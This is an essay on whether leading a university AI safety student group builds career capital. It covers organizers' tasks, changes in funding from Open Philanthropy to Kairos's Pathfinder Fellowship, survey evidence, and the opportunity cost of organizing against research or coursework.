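# Is leading an AI safety student group good career capital?

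## What organizers do and how they are supported

An AI safety student group is a university club whose members study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and the work that might reduce them. Some groups focus on technical research, others on policy, and many run programs in both. Many grew out of student groups for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. An organizer is a student or recent graduate who leads such a group or one of its programs, usually alongside a degree. According to *Head of Groups* (2026), a job description from Kairos, the nonprofit that gives these groups most of their support, there are nearly 100 AI safety groups worldwide.

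Organizing is a kind of field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training or connecting them. Direct work is research, engineering or policy work on AI safety itself. Many organizers hope to do direct work later, so it matters to them how much their time running a group will help with that.

### Career capital

Career capital means the assets that improve a person's later career options. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defines it as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that can help someone have a bigger impact in the future. Its article *Our new series on building skills* (2024) lists five parts: skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and runway (savings).

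The parts of career capital that matter most to a student organizer are skills, knowledge of the field, contacts and credentials. 80,000 Hours counts skills and knowledge together, but an organizer may become very good at booking rooms and chairing meetings while learning little about AI. Savings matter less, because few undergraduates now earn anything from organizing.

Whether organizing helps the organizer is a separate question from whether it helps the group's members or the field, but people who write about student groups often treat the three as one. For example, the 2026 call for applications to Kairos's program for organizers, reproduced in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026), recommends organizing as one of the highest-leverage things to do "for the field, and for your own trajectory."

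Most of the published evidence is about members. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, who founded the group at the University of British Columbia (UBC), reports how far participants in the group's technical course agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean was 3.41 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 at the last, while the median stayed at 3.5. Dropout alone could explain the rise if the six people who left had started at about 2.7 on average. Either way, the figures don't measure what organizers gained, since an organizer could learn a great deal from running a course that changed nobody's plans.

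Josh also wrote that the multiplier argument helped persuade him to start the group. According to this argument, a student does more good by bringing several others into a field than by training alone. Even if that is true, running a group could leave the organizer worse placed for a research job.

Bergal and Zabel, who ran grantmaking for student groups at the foundation Open Philanthropy, surveyed people working on the projects the two valued most. Respondents gave EA groups 6–7% of the credit they gave to all EA-related sources for their career paths, and two-thirds to three-quarters of that share went to student groups. These figures do not separate former organizers from people who only attended.

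Placement counts have the same weakness, because a count of "members" can include the people who ran the group. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reported that more than 15 members had found paid fellowships or full-time roles since its previous update. One of its success stories, Parv, was an organizer who became chief of staff at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

### The work over an academic year

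The UBC group's first year, 2024–25, shows what organizers do to start a group from nothing. Georgia Tech's group did the same work at a larger scale in 2025–26.

Organizers start preparing in the summer. The UBC founders joined a mentoring program, applied for money and built a website in less than a day. They looked for colleagues at events, in the university's EA club and in online channels, and began the year as a team of four. Organizers then spend the first weeks of term recruiting members. UBC's launch event drew more than 50 people, three of whom volunteered on the spot. The founders advertised in several ways, and department newsletters worked best.

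Organizers then run the introductory course, a weekly reading and discussion program for newcomers. Groups often call it a "fellowship", but it has little in common with a research fellowship such as MATS, where participants do mentored and often paid research. UBC's organizers received 58 applications in the fall, accepted 32 people, and sorted them into four sections by availability and technical knowledge. Each section met for two hours a week over dinner, with about an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion. Georgia Tech's organizers received 244 applications in one fall, 150 for the technical course and 94 for the policy course, and accepted about 80. Their technical sections shrank by about half by the end of the course, so they now suggest starting with 10 to 12 people to end with five or six.

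Reading groups are smaller but still take time to prepare. UBC's policy group drew about five people a session, and its facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning the discussion.

Technical training takes more work from both organizers and participants. UBC accepted 15 of 26 applicants to a program based on ARENA, a curriculum in the engineering skills that AI safety research requires. The participants met for four hours every Thursday evening for seven weeks and got halfway through the first chapter. Georgia Tech's organizers tried lighter supervision, with mentoring on request, but gave it up. Only two of about 40 participants still work with the group. The organizers now run self-contained workshops of two to three hours.

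Georgia Tech's group held eight speaker events in the year, with a median in-person attendance of about 45 in the spring. Its organizers advise writing to speakers two to three months ahead and settling the logistics about six weeks ahead. They think one-to-one meetings are probably a group's most neglected tool. The group's leaders hold about four a week with newcomers, and experienced organizers also meet new team members for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two.

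Organizers have to find rooms and manage money throughout the year. The UBC founders chose not to register as an official club, to avoid the paperwork, and then struggled to find venues. Georgia Tech's organizers met individually with about eight professors, and one result was a free conference room. Someone also has to draw up a budget, order food and account for the spending.

New organizers have to find successors sooner than they expect. Both UBC founders were in their final year, so they had to start looking almost as soon as they had founded the group, and only one participant in the fall course wanted to lead a section in the spring. The founders advise talking one-to-one with the most engaged members and keeping written notes for every role. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes sending promising course graduates a call for new organizers each semester.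 Georgia Tech adds a two-week trial, on the grounds that applications and interviews reveal little about how people work.

### Four kinds of organizer

Advice for one kind of organizer often does not fit another, because their jobs differ in hours, tasks and what the organizer gives up.

A founder starts without members, rooms or a reputation, and does most jobs at first. There is room for many more founders. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project Kairos funds to find founders, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities in July 2026. Its leaders warn that starting a group takes courage and a lot of time.

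The director of an existing group inherits a name, a mailing list and usually a team. Compared with a founder, the director spends more of their time choosing people, training organizers and dealing with faculty. Georgia Tech's organizers recommend that a research lead not fill in finance spreadsheets. That is sensible where newer organizers can take over the task, but a founder working alone has to do it.

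Leading a single program is a narrower job. Justice, a PhD student in computer science, led UBC's technical training, answering questions and giving advice on the material. That job uses technical knowledge every week, which organizing a speaker series may not, and it has a fixed end. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* recommends paying course facilitators to attract qualified people, so a program leader may be paid even where the director is a volunteer.

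Full-time organizers are usually graduates employed to run the group. Such posts are rare. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024), which supports EA groups, was funding only two full-time university organizers at the end of 2024. Full-time organizers give up a salary elsewhere rather than time for coursework, and they need to think about their next employer much sooner than a second-year student does.

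### How funding changed

Confusion between these roles does the most harm when it comes to pay. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, launched its University Organizer Fellowship in 2022. Under the early terms, full-time US funding started at $60,000 to $95,000 a year for people who were not undergraduates and $45,000 to $80,000 for undergraduates, prorated for part-time work. If full time meant 40 hours a week, an undergraduate who worked ten hours a week would have earned a quarter of the full-time rate, or $11,250 to $20,000 over a full year.

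Bergal and Zabel argued that the work justified the money because organizers had to master difficult topics, mentor and manage other students, and run complex events, often without a manager or mentor of their own. Bergal and Zabel also wanted to make community building a more attractive career. The fellowship did not include mentoring. By the time they explained the program in 2022, they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated.

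Under later terms, Open Philanthropy paid part-time organizers by the hour, typically $21–27 for US undergraduates and $25–32 for others. Most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. Organizers could spend up to 10% of their funded time studying their group's subject, for example by reading machine learning papers, so the grant paid for some career capital. Open Philanthropy (2024) put total funding from 2022 to April 2024 at about $5.9 million, across AI safety, EA and other groups.

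*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) explains two changes the foundation announced in December 2024. EA groups would from then on apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism for funding, and undergraduates in any kind of group could no longer apply for stipends after December 31. AI safety groups could still get their expenses paid, and a January 2025 edit clarified that graduate students in non-EA groups could still get stipends.

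Rose called the decision on stipends difficult. In the foundation's surveys, organizers reported that stipends had raised their motivation, effectiveness and hours by a substantive but not enormous amount, and that some could not have organized at all without the money. They also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments. Rose did not want organizers who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their pay as well.

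A commenter, Jason, objected that unpaid organizing favors students whose families can support them, and proposed an exception for financial need. An organizer who replied to the Centre for Effective Altruism said she had not thought she could combine her studies, a job and running a group, and that a part-time grant had solved the problem. A role is weaker evidence of ability on a CV if only some students can afford to take it. It is unknown how many students the change shut out. The Centre said at the time that it would cover EA groups' expenses but had no system for paying part-time organizers, and that it was still considering one.

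In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university program and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, which it expected to give organizers more active support.

### The Pathfinder Fellowship

Kairos, founded in 2024, combined the money with its own mentoring program and named the result the Pathfinder Fellowship. It is open to students anywhere in the world who help lead an AI safety group or plan to found one. According to Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, they must also know enough to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner.

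Fellows have three weekly one-hour calls with a mentor who is an experienced organizer, after which Kairos expects them to meet monthly or bimonthly. They also get workshops, a Slack community and career advice. At launch, Kairos promised each group $500 to start, and more based on a budget that the fellow drafts with the mentor's help. Most groups get the money on a card with a spending limit, so it does not pass through the organizer's bank account.

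Undergraduates get mentoring and a group budget, but Kairos does not pay them for their time. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* offers stipends only to graduate students, and the July 2026 call had the same rule. Not every graduate student will receive one, since Kairos referred to "select" organizers at the launch. The spring 2026 form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, required applicants to state how many graduate organizers would spend at least 15 hours a week on the group, excluding research. Kairos may be using 15 hours as a threshold for stipends, although the form does not make it a rule.

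| Organizer | Group expenses and mentoring | Pay for the organizer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, AI safety group | Through Pathfinder, if accepted | None from Kairos |
| Graduate student, AI safety group | Through Pathfinder, if accepted | Stipend possible |
| Student, EA group | Centre for Effective Altruism | None for part-time work as of December 2024 |
| Full-time organizer, AI safety group | Through the group | No standing program; Kairos plans to fund regional organizers |

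Applications for the fall 2026 round of Kairos' Pathfinder program closed on July 28 and the program began on August 7, so a student who takes over a group in the fall may miss it. In 2025, however, Kairos held another round that closed on November 23. Each organizer had to apply individually for fall 2026, which took about an hour and included recording answers to two questions (Kairos, *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, 2026). Organizers who have been through the program can apply for funding without mentoring at any time of year through Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants*.

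In fall 2025, Kairos had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Kairos (2026) reported that the program had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, and that Coefficient Giving had provided $50 million for two years of work across all Kairos programs. Kairos has set aside $9.5 million of its two-year funding for university groups.

Some of that growth may create jobs for former organizers. Kairos is looking to fund regional organizers who would each serve several groups, and to set up residencies where organizers learn from other groups. It is also piloting Talent Commons, a database that hiring organizations can use to find people who have taken part in field-building programs and consented to being listed.

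## What the role gives the organizer

Full-time organizers have made the strongest claims for the role. After a few months in the job, one at EA Oxford argued that running an EA or AI safety group at a top university can be very useful to some people early in their careers. The organizer said the job leaves time to think hard about important problems, offers more varied tasks than most entry-level jobs, and builds a wide network. They also cited good pay, since Open Philanthropy's early full-time rates still applied. But they worried that they were rationalizing their own choice, and thought the job was wrong for most people, including anyone who needs to prove specific expertise for a technical role.

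80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism fieldbuilding* recommends running a group as a volunteer, since students practice useful skills, make connections and gain a charitable activity for their résumé. Organizing full-time may build less career capital than another job, because the position is "harder to use as a credential", especially outside EA community building. Unlike a student volunteer, who is also earning a degree, a full-time organizer may have only the group to show for the year.

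80,000 Hours still gives this warning in its newer advice. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career review that Aaron Gertler wrote in April 2026, strongly recommends field-building for its impact but rates its career capital outside AI safety as relatively weak. It adds that people move more easily from direct work into field-building than the other way. These warnings deserve some weight because 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organization and has an incentive to praise the work.

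### Skills

An organizer recruits, teaches, speaks in public, and manages a budget and volunteers, often in the same week. UBC's founders began with four people and ended the year with a leadership team of 12. When Lucy left in the second semester to work on AI safety full-time at the Pivotal Fellowship in London, her colleagues gave each program its own lead.

Organizers get feedback quickly because they can survey one group of participants and change the course for the next. Supervision is scarcer, and 80,000 Hours warns that field-builders may get less training from experienced colleagues than people in direct work do. A Pathfinder mentor helps but does not watch the organizer work. Some critics think other jobs teach more.

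The evidence that organizers learn these skills is mostly self-reported. *Leadership Skills and Wages* (Kuhn and Weinberger, 2002) addresses a broader question, using three US datasets to compare the adult earnings of men who had and had not held leadership positions in high school. With cognitive skills held constant, the leaders earned 4% more under a broad definition of leadership in 1971 and 24% more under a narrow definition in 1992. The published version (Kuhn and Weinberger, 2005) puts the range at 4% to 33% and reports that differences in many other physical and psychological traits did not explain the gap. Former leaders were also more likely to become managers, and the wage premium for leadership skills was higher in managerial jobs.

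Kuhn and Weinberger did not claim that leading caused the higher pay. *High School Experiences, the Gender Wage Gap, and the Selection of Occupation* (2015) also covers women and compares students within the same school. It suggests, as one possible explanation, that leadership could build skills that employers reward years later. The results could mean that organizing teaches people to manage, but they could equally mean that future managers like to organize.

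These skills apply most directly to jobs in operations, program management, events and research management. Demand for this work may hold up better than demand for junior technical work. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in late 2025. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it, and to value strategic judgment and work with people more.

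### Knowledge of the field

Leading the same introductory course several times is a good way to learn the material, because organizers have to explain its ideas to newcomers and answer their objections. They also have some choice over what they study. UBC's policy facilitators often picked readings on topics that interested them. Justice, who ran the group's technical training, worked through the curriculum on his own before the program started. He thought he had reviewed more practical fundamentals than he would have as a teaching assistant.

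Most of this knowledge is broad and introductory. Field-builders work across many areas of AI safety, often at a shallow level, and 80,000 Hours thinks direct work makes it easier to become an expert in one area. Georgia Tech's organizers are moving their course from technical papers toward strategy and the case for AI safety. That may keep more participants, but the people who teach the course will get less technical practice.

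People who study hiring disagree about how much broad knowledge is worth. Topaz and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, write about generalists, the people who manage programs and run organizations. They argue that an experienced outsider can usually fill a job in finance or law, but that someone who manages programs or talent needs to know the field well enough to spot good opportunities. Several interviewees in *AI safety is maturing* (2026) thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgment and outside relationships take years to build. If these interviewees are right, an organizer's knowledge is an advantage over other students, but an experienced applicant could soon catch up by reading.

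Research employers want research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope a project without constant guidance. MATS Research describes it as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. Booking speakers and leading discussions give little practice in it. Selective research fellowships also look mainly for research ability, so an organizer who wants a place has to produce research as well as run the group. Georgia Tech's organizers found that people who had finished their introductory course generally did not yet meet the bar for programs like MATS.

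Teichman's interviewees said the main gap in governance was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. He held fewer interviews in this area, so the finding is less certain. A policy reading group can teach which agencies exist and what they regulate, but not much about how officials negotiate or when a proposal has a chance. People mostly learn that by working in a government office.

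### Contacts

Contacts are probably the best-supported benefit. Organizers meet speakers, funders and organizers from other universities, and they have a reason to write to people who might ignore an ordinary student. Lucy and Josh found that leading a group made it easier to reach professionals, and they advise organizers to contact them often. Kairos offers Pathfinder fellows career advice from mentors at organizations such as METR, MATS and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

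These contacts matter because of how AI safety organizations hire. They have few senior people to supervise juniors, so a hiring mistake is a serious problem. According to MATS Research, they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgment they know. General academic references count for little. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was "just so much easier" with someone he already knew.

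To get a useful reference from someone, the organizer has to do some work with them, not just meet them. A researcher who has given a talk to the group can confirm that the event was well run, but knows little about how the organizer would do in a job. Ryan Kidd, who had co-organized the EA group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD, is an example of someone who went further. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that while he was a participant in MATS, he sent its co-organizer a document explaining how he would improve the program. He was invited to join the team and has co-led MATS since late 2022.

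Once an organizer can reach most people in AI safety through a single introduction, another contact in the field adds little. Someone in government or another industry may add much more, and is often older and better placed to teach a profession. An organizer's AI safety contacts also depend on the same funding. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that donors with ties to EA dominate AI safety funding, and that Coefficient alone has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. If that funding shrank, the organizer and many of these contacts could be looking for jobs at the same time.

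### The credential inside and outside the field

Employers in AI safety have good reasons to take organizing experience seriously. Topaz and colleagues, drawing on conversations with about 30 senior leaders and on their own hiring, report that a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. They say other openings may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people with the commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general competence the job requires. A student who has run a good group can offer some evidence of all three.

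Topaz and colleagues write that people typically get into generalist work by running a strong university group and then hoping that a field-building organization makes them an offer. One employer replied to their post that it had focused its outreach "very intensely" on EA and AI safety group organizers. Another commenter, whose experience was mostly in educational programs, called organizing a decent but imperfect proxy for careful thinking and the ability to work with others. 80,000 Hours has seen many student organizers do well in other field-building roles.

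Few field-building jobs are open to beginners, even though good candidates are scarce. Topaz and colleagues estimate that Pathfinder and the field-building places in the Astra Fellowship, run by the research center Constellation, together lead to only five to ten hires of field-building generalists a year. Even if all ten hires came from Pathfinder, fewer than one in ten of the organizers that Kairos now supports would get such a job. Most organizers want to do research, so they are not competing for these jobs. But as the program grows, having led an AI safety group also becomes less unusual on a CV.

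The people who praise the credential also work closely together. Topaz and colleagues published their post to announce a residency for generalists that Kairos and Constellation were about to run. Topaz and Bergal commented on drafts of Gertler's review for 80,000 Hours, and Coefficient Giving, where Bergal works, funds Kairos, Constellation and 80,000 Hours. They may well be right about the shortage, but their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

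The credential is weaker outside the field. 80,000 Hours compares how three jobs would sound to a stranger: studying leading AI models, advising a senator on technology, and helping to organize an AI policy fellowship. The first two may sound better on a CV, because someone who does not know AI safety will not see why the third matters. Organizers also have less work to show than researchers, who can show a paper. An ordinary employer may see the group as one more student society. Leading one still has some value, particularly if the organizer can say how many people and how much money they managed.

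Students who hope to do a PhD have to consider what academics think of AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared this attitude to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." An organizer's job is to recruit, so the role may attract more of this suspicion than a research project would.

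But Krueger and Saphra were talking about the wider AI safety community, and Saphra also called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science today. Faculty interest varies by university. UBC's founders struggled to interest faculty. At Georgia Tech, organizers got verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to an AI safety research center, and the dean of the College of Computing approved the plan. A student there could plausibly get a good academic reference from organizing.

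### What happened to former organizers

Published career stories are encouraging. Georgia Tech members found positions in 2025–26 at places including MATS, the Anthropic Fellows program, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, though the group calls that year an outlier. Parv, the organizer now at METR, joined the team within about a week of a dinner with another member and later did the Astra Fellowship.

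Lucy and Josh say organizing was their way into the field, because it connected them to conferences, workshops and fellowships that weren't available in Vancouver. They have since moved on to direct work. But they had some contact with the field before founding the group. In May 2024, they attended a three-day workshop in the Bay Area, where they met organizers from other universities.

Trevor Levin is the clearest example of someone getting a job soon after organizing. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), he recounts working on policy at a nonprofit housing developer and then starting a joint degree in law and public policy. A few months before ChatGPT's release in 2022, he paused the degree to spend a year on AI safety outreach at top universities. Near the end of that year, Coefficient Giving hired him as a grantmaker in AI governance. His year of outreach probably helped,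 but he also had policy experience that most student organizers lack.

Gabriel Wu directed Harvard's AI safety group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he named the chance to visit Constellation and the students in the group who noticed him early and pushed him to apply for things. A member who never led anything could have had the same help. Wu also completed a research bootcamp, applied for an internship at Redwood Research and worked with the Alignment Research Center before joining OpenAI.

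Such cases cannot show that organizing caused the success. A selection effect is likely, because groups choose organizers who already look promising. Georgia Tech's organizers look for members with impressive achievements in their own fields and tell them they would make good organizers. They also report that almost everyone in the group who completed a competitive fellowship had shown an interest in AI safety early on. Many of these people might have done well without the role.

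Georgia Tech and UBC also don't report how many former organizers failed to find work in AI safety or left the field, and Georgia Tech counts organizers together with other members. Without those numbers, nobody can work out an organizer's chances of finding work in the field, or test the claim that organizers' own careers are a group's main result.

### The surveys of 2020 and 2023

Advocates of student groups often cite two larger surveys by Open Philanthropy, which was funding many of the groups. It ran the first between September and November 2020. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that about 200 people took part, most of them invited because the foundation or its advisers expected them to have especially valuable careers. Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories" and thinks most of the influences reported date from 2015 to 2018.

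Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that when respondents listed the few things that had affected them most, they named EA groups more often than any of the other 33 influences Open Phil was looking for. However, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the credit that respondents gave to groups, or 53% when Rose gave some respondents more weight, so the average may not apply to groups at other universities.

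In the same survey, Rose notes that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that leading the group was important to how it had affected them, for example because the role drew them further into EA ideas. Rose gives no figure for them.

The second survey is the source of the claim that university groups are the most common influence on AI safety careers. Bergal reports that in 2023, 82 of 329 respondents (25%) listed a university group among their four most important influences. The next most common were 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%). The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so not all of them were in AI safety.

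Bergal warns that the foundation found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves. Respondents may also have thought first of projects the foundation funded, because they knew the foundation was asking. The answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through EA than do now.

Both surveys measure what influenced people already in or near the field, not what a student gains by leading a group instead of attending one. A fairer test would compare organizers with similar students who wanted the role and did not get it. Open Philanthropy's early records might have allowed a comparison like this, since the foundation did not offer funding to every organizer it evaluated. But it picked the funded organizers partly for their promise, and some of the others may have run their groups anyway.

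## What the role displaces

The opportunity cost of leading a group is the value of the best other use of the organizer's time, which might be research, coursework or a paid job. Classes and assignments already fill much of a student's week. If they leave 20 hours free, spending ten on the group takes up half of that time.

### The complaint about outreach

In 2022 emma-w1, a Stanford student with a grant to organize full-time for a summer, published *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building*, a post about university EA groups. It contrasts marketing with building skills, for example by studying a problem in depth or testing a possible career. Marketing here includes running introductory courses, finding venues and emailing speakers, as well as advertising.

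The author guessed that over 60% of organizers spent more than 70 to 80% of their group time on marketing, and proposed that the vast majority should spend less than half. These figures came from informal conversations in which organizers made rough estimates in about five minutes, and one put their own share at about 90%. The author was not confident in the numbers and hoped someone would run a proper survey.

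According to the post, a group's most promising members tend to become its organizers. They then spend their time pitching to students who mostly aren't interested, and the few who are interested often start recruiting too. Meanwhile the organizers don't find out whether they would be good at research or policy, and they lack skills in other areas, "so community building becomes the default path."

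As a remedy, the author suggests that organizers choose something they want to learn and invite others to join them, for example by reading a research report together, entering a forecasting competition or planning their careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Framing Outreach*, a guide for organizers, similarly advises top organizers to spend more time building skills, or helping members build theirs, than on outreach. Helping members is good for the group, but the organizer may learn little from it.

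A percentage target can also hide how much time the role takes. An organizer who spends 10 hours a week on outreach could reach an even split by adding 10 hours of study, for a total of 20 hours a week on top of a degree.

### What other organizers replied

Many commenters agreed with the general advice but thought it went too far. One objected that the definition of marketing lumped pitching EA together with running a course or planning a talk. That objection is stronger for AI safety groups, where someone who teaches a technical course may be practicing skills they need for research.

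Others worried that if the most engaged students don't advertise a new group, probably nobody will. One commenter thought a lone organizer might be right to spend 90% of their time on emails, food and one-to-one meetings. A founder is therefore less free to follow the post's advice than the director of an established group.

Another commenter suggested that two or three students focus mainly on outreach while everyone else prepares for direct work. This commenter also rated the career capital more highly than the post did, because running a group of volunteers teaches a lot about management. Someone else replied that professionals could do the mass outreach, and that students who were serious about the subject would make more convincing recruiters. The first commenter agreed that students should probably put their own learning first if professionals could cover that work. The regional organizers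 Kairos hopes to fund might eventually take on some of the outreach.

How much an organizer gains from logistics work depends on the job they want. One commenter noted that getting people to a conference teaches little to someone who only wants to do technical research, but that operations is a useful skill in itself. emma-w1 called a similar criticism fair, except for people who want to work in operations. The author still worried that too many people were going into operations and community building without developing other abilities.

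One student commented that they had avoided organizing their university's EA group because "it's better to skill up", and regretted it. They had also greatly underestimated how many students would be interested. They didn't say whether they regretted missing the experience or the chance to recruit people, and only the experience would have been career capital.

### The multiplier argument

People usually defend time spent on outreach with the multiplier argument. *Building a campus EA group in no time* makes a strong version of it. Its author, a graduate student who works part-time at Coefficient Giving, believes that each hour spent building Princeton's EA group has had about as much impact as an hour of grantmaking. A dozen members were spending their summers at organizations the author considers high-impact, and 150 students were taking part in a summer learning program, but the author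 doesn't estimate how many would have done something similar without the group.

Lucy and Josh have some evidence from UBC on whether a group changes career plans. In the survey of the group's technical course, participants' average agreement that they intended to pursue an AI safety career rose by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Josh had hoped that many students would choose such careers once they heard strong arguments about the risks, because students often put little thought into choosing a career.

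This survey is a weak test, even apart from the people who dropped out. If the standard deviation of the answers was about one point, two unrelated groups of 22 and 16 people would typically differ by about a third of a point by chance, which is more than the rise. Many of the same people presumably answered both times, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can compare each person's two answers, which would have made a small change easier to detect. The survey also had no comparison group, and stating an intention is much easier than changing careers.

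The average could also hide a large change in one person, since a participant who moved from 2 to 5 would raise the average of 16 people by 0.19. The survey is therefore evidence against Josh's hope that many students would change their plans, but a group might still find one or two people who go on to do important work. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group influenced at least some of them. Josh suggests that others held back because the jobs seemed out of reach, because of money or family expectations, or because such a decision takes months or years.

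Even a large multiplier from recruiting others would not be career capital for the organizer. An organizer who brought five excellent researchers into the field could have done a great deal of good without learning any machine learning. One commenter on the 2022 post thought recruiting five such people might be the most impactful part of someone's career, but that expertise in a particular problem would probably give the organizer more career options. The commenter was less sure this applied to organizers who manage people and projects. The organizer may still benefit later, since recruits can become useful colleagues and a field-building employer may value the organizer's record.

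How much weight to give the multiplier depends partly on timing. *The career and the community* (2019) argues that most people in EA should focus on career capital rather than on doing good immediately for at least the first few years of their careers, though its author admits that it contains many unsubstantiated claims. A student who thinks AI safety needs more people now could reasonably disagree and organize anyway, but should take into account the training they would miss.

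### What the hours could buy

Suppose an organizer spends ten hours a week on a group for a 14-week semester, or 140 hours in all. If outreach and logistics take 80% of that time, 28 hours remain for learning, compared with 70 if they take half.

UBC's technical training also took 28 hours, enough for half of ARENA's first chapter. At the same pace, 70 hours would cover that chapter and a quarter of another of the same length. Justice, the facilitator, thought the participants would have got more from a weekend session, because they arrived tired on Thursday evenings. An organizer who studies after running an event may also be tired and learn less.

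The figures change if the organizing itself teaches something. If three of an organizer's eight hours of group work each week go on preparing a policy reading group like UBC's, that adds up to 42 hours over the semester. The value of those hours depends on how much the organizer learns from them:

| How the organizer spends the 140 hours | Hours of learning |
|---|---|
| 80% organizing, 20% study | 28 |
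| The same split, with 42 hours of preparation that is half as useful as study | 49 |
| The same split, with 42 hours of preparation that is as useful as study | 70 |
| 50% organizing, 50% study | 70 |

An organizer who chooses new readings on a subject they want to work on may come close to the third row, but one who runs the same introductory course for the fourth time probably won't. emma-w1 allowed for this in the original estimate, which counted finding the venue as marketing but left out time spent learning about a topic for an event if the knowledge would be valuable for the organizer's career.

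Practice in writing standard machine learning code may also become less valuable if AI takes over more junior technical work, as Teichman's interviewees expected. Students still need enough technical knowledge to choose a research question and notice when a result is wrong.

Organizers often lose the study time they planned. *Self-investment I think community builders should do* gives two reasons: it is hard to say no to members, and inexperienced organizers misjudge how much work a new project will take. Lucy and Josh also found that their programs took more time and energy than they expected. Events have set dates and people waiting for them, so reading is easier to postpone.

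### Coursework and grades

The 2022 post does not mention classes, which surprised a commenter who had founded Yale's EA group. The commenter had taken courses in writing, negotiation, entrepreneurship, marketing and the programming language R. Together these took much more time than founding the group, even within a single semester. Reading would have been a faster way to learn about EA, but the courses had deadlines and expert feedback. The commenter thought it was fine for organizers to spend most of their group time on outreach if they were learning useful skills elsewhere.

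In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, Denise Melchin recounts concentrating on EA community building and decisions about donations during her mathematics degree in Germany. She stopped trying to do well in her degree because she expected to work at an EA organization, where she thought grades wouldn't matter. She wanted to be a researcher but made few attempts to build research skills, and she did little to learn programming. She later concluded that most of her EA volunteering had brought her little career capital.

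In 2018 she applied for about seven research and grantmaking roles. She reached the last stage four times, but her only offer was a trial, which fell through because the organization couldn't provide a visa. She started what she calls a "real job", as a data analyst in the UK Civil Service, almost three years after graduating. Organizing was only part of the problem, since she also blames herself for applying to so few jobs and only at EA organizations. But weak grades and a lack of other skills left her with fewer alternatives when those applications failed.

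Students can lead without falling behind in class. Anderson and Lu (2017), in *Learning to Manage and Managing to Learn*, studied a Chinese secondary school where students received classroom leadership positions at random. Because of this, the leaders should not have differed systematically from their classmates beforehand, which addresses the selection effect that makes Kuhn and Weinberger's earnings figures hard to interpret. Leadership raised students' test scores and made them more likely to take initiative. Anderson and Lu concluded that leading may build skills, not only reveal existing ones.

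This is good evidence that leadership can teach something, but it applies only partly to university organizers. The students were teenagers with positions in their own classrooms. An AI safety organizer works outside class and may have to choose between planning an event and finishing an assignment. The experiment also did not measure later careers.

*Effects of Classroom-based Team Experiences on Undergraduate Student Leadership Development* gives weaker but more direct evidence about university students. The study covered 285 engineering students in design courses made up entirely of team projects. Students reported few overall gains in leadership from the courses. Seniors who were heavily involved in student organizations gained more than seniors with little or no involvement, although people already developing as leaders may have joined more organizations. Students also rated their own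 skills more highly than their peers rated them, which is a reason to be careful with organizers' accounts of what they learned.

### Research, teaching or a job

A research project is the obvious alternative for someone who wants a research career, but a student who gives up organizing won't necessarily finish one. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative gave project ideas, teams and mentoring from its organizers to people who had completed its introductory course. It expected only two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. The main reason people gave was that both the participants and the organizers managing them lacked time.

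Other attempts got even less far. Georgia Tech's group asked course graduates to choose outside mentors, propose ideas and do research sprints of one or two weeks, but none went on to pursue a project independently. At UBC, nobody completed an optional project over the reading break, and only two people came to a small hackathon the week before finals. Research is therefore probably a better choice than organizing for a future researcher who has a supervisor, a question they can answer and enough time to finish. A student without these may not do anything in particular with the time they would have spent organizing.

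Justice had a more definite alternative: he would have worked as a teaching assistant if he had not run UBC's technical training. Running the training took less time, so he had more left for research. He would most have liked to be paid to do AI safety research directly, but the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for such work, had rejected his application. An undergraduate with no paid teaching to give up would need to make a different comparison.

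Justice still recommended that AI safety researchers generally do research rather than run programs. He made an exception for someone who could help on a Saturday without being less productive the following week, because answering questions is less demanding than solving the problems.

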